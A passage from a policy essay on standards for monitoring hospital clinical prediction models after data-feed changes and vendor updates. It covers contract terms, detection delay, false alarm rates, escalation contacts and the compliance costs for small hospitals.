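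A useful contract would require the manufacturer to list every code and unit that its model reads, because otherwise a laboratory manager can't tell which of thousands of codes matter. The hospital would agree to send its new code list, say, 30 days before changing its laboratory system, and the manufacturer would agree to test that list before the change. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises healthcare providers to review their agreements, because many functions will now depend on contracts instead of certification. An independent hospital will probably have less power to negotiate than a large chain.

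If the EHR supplier also made the model, one company controls both the interface and the formula. That removes one handover, but the supplier still has to learn about the laboratory's new code.

### Proposals for a standard on automatic updates

A standard for automatic updates would have to cover at least seven matters. No published document seems to cover them all with numbers, although separate rules and proposals address each one:

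| Matter | Closest rule or proposal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of interface changes | ONC's certification rules | Number of days; proprietary interfaces; local codes |
| Permitted range of change | FDA guidance on change control plans | Size of the range |
| Detection delay | ISO/TS 24971-2, on how often to check for drift | How soon a check must detect a given fault |
| False alarm rate | Dolin and colleagues' tests with known error rates | Acceptable rate; records that are not independent |
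| Named person for escalation | EU AI Act, on competent staff for oversight | Who responds at night; who may suspend the model |
| Rollback time | ISO/TS 24971-2, on rollback criteria | Number of hours |
| Audit record | ISO/TS 24971-2, on versions of models and data | Format, and how long to keep it |

Detection delay matters more than rollback time. Suppose a faulty update causes two extra missed sepsis cases a week. Restoring the old version within an hour instead of a day prevents about a quarter of a missed case. Detecting the fault after one day instead of five weeks prevents nearly ten missed cases.

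But a single limit in days on detection delay would not work for every hospital. A hospital with 50 admissions a week would need nearly five weeks of patients to detect a doubling of its sepsis rate, while the invented hospital needs half a week. For changes in outcomes, a standard could set the limit in patients instead.

A fault in the data feed, such as an unknown code, can be detected sooner. The smaller hospital would have about six creatinine results a day, three of them with the new code, so a list of new codes would almost certainly reveal the problem on the first day. A limit of one or two days would therefore be realistic for unknown codes at both hospitals.

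A false alarm rate also needs a unit. At one false alarm per hospital per year, a manufacturer that monitors the same model at 40 hospitals would get 40 a year, almost one a week. It might then loosen its alarm limits and take longer to detect real faults.

Naming one person to contact about problems with a model would take little effort, and many hospitals may need to do it. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held several groups accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter held four. Several groups may review a model more thoroughly than one, but a nurse who sees strange scores overnight needs one phone number to call. The person who answers also needs permission to suspend the model.

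The main objection to a detailed standard is its cost to small hospitals. Mayo's team spent six months building a monitoring page for one model. A small hospital would need much the same software and skills but would spread the cost over far fewer patients. If the duty were too heavy, the hospital might stop using the model, which would help patients only if whatever it used instead was better.

Developers object to the cost of compliance too. The US health department estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs. But Legal 500 reports that ONC assumes developers will invest their savings instead of directly lowering prices. Hospitals could therefore take on more checking without paying less for the software.

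A standard could reduce the burden on hospitals by requiring the manufacturer to run the feed checks for all its customers. Each hospital would send only the daily number of patients, the share of missing values for each input and any new codes, so no patient records would have to leave the hospital. The manufacturer would build the software once and could warn other hospitals when it found a fault at one. Each hospital would still have to check outcomes, keep a fallback ready and respond when the manufacturer reports a problem.
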